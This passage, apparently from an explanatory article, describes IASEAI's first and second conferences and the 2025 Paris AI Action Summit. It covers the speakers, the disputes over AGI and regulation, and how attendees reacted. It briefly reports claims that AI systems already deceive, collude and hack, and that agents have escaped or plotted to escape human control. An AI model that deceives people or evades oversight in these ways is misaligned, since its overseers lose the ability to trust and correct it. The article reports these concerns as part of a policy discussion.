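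### The first conference

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosted the conference at its headquarters and advertised it as free, with a livestream. Attendance in person was by invitation, and people had to apply with a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The programme had more than 40 talks, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute.

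Russell opened by telling the audience that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but that "we are currently pursuing a third option". According to *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, by an analyst at the business research firm Forrester, he compared the situation to the whole human race boarding an aircraft that has to stay in the air forever, with no safety standards. Small risks add up over time. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With the limit Russell proposed a year later, one in 100 million per year, the chance would be 99.999%.

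Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, spoke remotely about whether AI systems understand language. He responded to critics who call chatbots a kind of autocomplete. He said a language model works out what each word means from the words around it rather than storing sentences, and that people also reconstruct their memories, sometimes getting the details wrong. He thought the machines' main advantage was that copies of the same AI model can share trillions of bits almost at once, so each copy can learn what the others have learned, while a person can pass on knowledge only in small pieces. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that he found this "very scary". He wanted scientists to reach a consensus on whether AI understands, as they eventually did on climate change, because otherwise people will misjudge what it can do.

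Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, was in the audience and didn't think this question mattered much. He wrote about the conference for The Conversation, and his university republished the article as *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. He argued that AI systems already deceive, collude and hack, and that people need controls on that behaviour whether or not it counts as intelligence. Salmon is probably right when it comes to regulation, since a rule against deception doesn't depend on what the deceiver understands. Hinton's question matters more for forecasting, because someone who thinks a chatbot is only autocomplete won't prepare for what it may learn to do next.

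SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's account, reports that Margaret Mitchell, from the ethics side, argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, meaning programs that can write and run their own code without a person's approval. She had posted a paper on them that week with Luccioni and two other colleagues at Hugging Face. They reasoned that the risk to people grows as people give a program more control. The owner of a program that only drafts emails can correct a mistake before anyone else sees it, but if the program can also send emails and move money, the damage may be done before the owner notices. Mitchell's conclusion is close to Russell's, but her argument doesn't assume a superintelligent machine.

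The speakers were less united on whether to build AGI at all. Max Tegmark wanted to prevent it and to develop "tool AI" for particular jobs such as health care. According to *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by the Wellington computer scientist Alistair Knott, Tegmark said that the sandwich shop next to OpenAI's headquarters has to meet more safety standards than AI does. He wanted AI companies to need approval before a release, as drug companies do. Anca Dragan runs AI safety at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI. ICT4Peace reports that she spoke about safety and responsibility on the way to AGI. She agreed that there is a technical path to misalignment, in which AI systems pursue something other than what people want. The Forrester analyst heard an "overwhelming consensus" against pursuing AGI without knowing how to control it. Someone at DeepMind can accept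 that position because it allows AGI to be pursued once people know how to control it, whereas Tegmark was asking for something closer to a ban.

Kate Crawford talked about the resources AI consumes. Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce consumption, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If a new model halves the energy needed to answer a question and people then ask three times as many questions, total energy use rises by half. Knott records that she wanted regulators to make companies account for their energy sources, emissions and product lifecycles, and suggested that the EU's AI Act could treat climate damage as one of the risks to assess.

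The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that the interests of AI companies don't match those of society and that regulation can only partly correct this. His argument is awkward for CHAI's approach. The person in a single-person assistance game might own a company that profits from addictive videos, and a machine that passes CHAI's test could then make the videos more addictive.

Evi Micha's talk covered a mathematical version of the same problem, how to combine the wishes of many people. Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better, then giving each answer a score $r$ that fits their choices. They often use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $e^{r(a)}/(e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)})$. Micha showed that this model violates basic principles of social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual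 preferences into a group decision.

Majority rule is one such principle. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to B. But if everyone compares every pair, B wins seven comparisons and A wins six, so the model gives B the highest score. B overtakes A because all five people prefer B to C, even though nobody ranks C first. Micha proposed new rules for learning the scores from people's comparisons.

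### The Call to Action and the summit

IASEAI ended the conference by issuing its Call to Action, a ten-point statement to lawmakers, academics and the public. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, it included calls to recognise the significance of recent AI developments, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increase publicly funded research. It also recommended global cooperation and binding safety standards.

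IASEAI issued the Call at a poor time to influence governments. It came out on a Friday and the summit opened the following Monday, but diplomats usually negotiate a summit's final statement well in advance. Knott thought the "big question" about the week's side events was how to get their content into the agreements that leaders sign.

Emmanuel Macron of France and Narendra Modi of India chaired the summit, which focused mostly on investment and competition. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, called the event a "successful fundraiser". *The embarrassing failure of the Paris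 AI Summit*, from the newsletter Transformer, complained of endless promotions for Mistral and other French start-ups.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, gave three causes for the change of mood. France wanted to show that Europe could do more than regulate American companies. Supporters of open-source AI had persuaded many people that the technology should be widely available. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost, which made governments think about who was ahead. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in his speech that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety.

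More than 90 countries attended, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, and 58 signed the final statement, by Knott's count. The Australian government said the statement reaffirmed an approach that would make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Knott found nothing concrete in it about safety, and no mention of the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The two descriptions are compatible, because governments can endorse safety without committing to any action. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

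The summit therefore produced no binding safety standards. There was plenty of money, but most of it went to companies and data centres, whereas IASEAI had asked for publicly funded research. In a statement accompanying the Call, Russell had said the "cooperative spirit" of the summits gave him hope. After the summit, he complained that "you cannot have innovation without safety".

### What attendees made of it

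Many published accounts of the first conference come from people with some connection to it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute endorsed Russell's appeal for action, but Hinton sits on its advisory board and another speaker, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, is an affiliate. Hadfield said that nobody yet knows what limits to set on AI, and that governments should start building the legal capacity to set them.

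Nikola Danaylov (2025), in *IASEAI’25 vs. The AI Action Summit*, had reservations about both events. He described the conference as a call for cooperation and the summit as a call for competition, and saw this as a divide between Europe and America. The events don't fit that divide well, since most of the conference's keynote speakers worked in North America and the French government hosted the summit, which put safety in the background.

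The Center for AI Policy, a sympathetic Washington group that campaigned for AI safety laws, made a more useful criticism in *IASEAI '25* (2025). Its representative thought the conference had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety. The group argued that the debate also has to include people who oppose regulation, whether they worry about economic competitiveness or national security or distrust government. Asking people to apply for an invitation probably made the problem worse, since someone who thinks AI safety is a waste of time is unlikely to send in a statement of interest.

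The Forrester analyst noticed that another group was largely missing. Academics, governments and AI developers attended, but hardly any of the ordinary businesses that buy AI did. The analyst thought these businesses had the most leverage, because they can refuse to buy a product until the developer shows that it is safe. Forrester sells advice to such companies, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but the point is a good one for an association with no power of its own. A bank choosing between two chatbots, for example, can ask for test results without waiting for a law.

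Salmon was sympathetic to the conference and critical of the summit, but parts of his article also challenge Russell's way of thinking. He argued that AI needs many controls besides regulation, including training and incident reporting, and that harm often comes from the way people, organisations and machines interact. For example, two trading programs could each stay within their limits and still cause a crash together. A proof about how one program behaves wouldn't rule that out unless it also covered everything the program might encounter.

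### Acceptance among ethics researchers

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, said in the Stanford HAI discussion that the week's side events had engaged seriously with "present-day harms". She singled out the conference as grounded and urgent, and credited it to IASEAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The Forrester analyst instead came away with a sense of "existential urgency". The conference had more than 40 talks, on subjects from disinformation to loss of control, so attendees could easily leave with different impressions.

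The Council seats held by Mitchell, Luccioni and Marcus are better evidence of acceptance than the talks, because Council members help write the association's policies, which takes more commitment than giving a lecture. These researchers evidently think that IASEAI is worth their time and that they can influence it. The growing list of affiliates, which includes academic ethics institutes, is also evidence of acceptance, though weaker.

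None of this shows that they now share Russell's fear of extinction. Mitchell can oppose fully autonomous agents because of the risk to people's privacy and savings, and Crawford can support regulation because of data centres' emissions. IASEAI appoints its Council, so the three researchers don't represent their field, and their seats aren't evidence of what Mitchell's co-authors Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru think of the association.

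The two groups also work together elsewhere. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published a declaration urging governments to act now to manage AI for the public good. The names on it include Crawford, Alondra Nelson, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, who is listed as IASEAI's president. It is easier for the two groups to stay allied on what governments should do than to agree on which danger is worst, and that alliance may be all IASEAI needs.

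### Objections from outside

Some people were glad that the summit had ignored the safety campaigners. Mark MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, named Russell and Tegmark among the disappointed, though he didn't mention IASEAI. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that politicians had adopted the phrase "AI safety" because it could cover real problems while also placating people who feared human extinction. He considered that fear far-fetched and a distraction from biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and bias. He welcomed the British government's decision, soon after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

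MacCarthy supports regulation and wants government institutes to keep testing AI models. Much of his list is also on IASEAI's, which includes a red line against advice on biological weapons. His claim about distraction is weaker than it looks. The British and American institutes whose testing he praises date from late 2023, when the Bletchley Park summit had made loss of control a subject for governments, so worry about extinction seems to have helped secure funding for their work on the risks he cares about. He and IASEAI disagree mainly over whether AI systems could escape human control, a possibility he dismissed in a few words.

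Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called AI regulation "medieval" at another side event, the AI, Science and Society conference, according to Knott. That conference took place in the same city within days of IASEAI's, so the opponents of regulation whom the Center for AI Policy wanted IASEAI to argue with were nearby.

### The second conference

IASEAI held its second conference with UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. It ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House in Paris (Jeremy Werner, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*, 2026). Russell asked the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world was developing AGI, had set up tests for dangerous behaviour, and then watched the systems fail them, plainly meaning that this was already happening. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals',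 researcher says* (2026) reports that his examples included AI agents escaping human control, or plotting to, the kind of risk MacCarthy had called far-fetched a year earlier.

More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the 2026 Paris conference, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). The article calls it the most important AI governance meeting of the year. It also mistakenly places India's AI summit in Mumbai instead of New Delhi, so its other details deserve some caution.

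Much of the programme was about who should check AI systems and by what standard. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, took part in a full-day workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?", and other participants proposed independent bodies to verify developers' claims. Nathan Walker presented an index of AI and human rights on a panel about human values, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. The Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre, sent a speaker, and its *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* stresses the need for international red lines and real-time monitoring of AI systems.

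UNESCO's member states did not commit to these proposals by providing the venue, but the association had at least gained a host through which it could reach most of the world's governments. However, the conference opened four days after Russell's panel in New Delhi, so this time the leaders had met before it began.

The United States sent no meaningful delegation, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, a summary of a press article about the conference. This must mean government officials, because American academics and campaigners spoke there. The US government's absence is a serious problem for international red lines, since many of the companies that would have to obey them are American.
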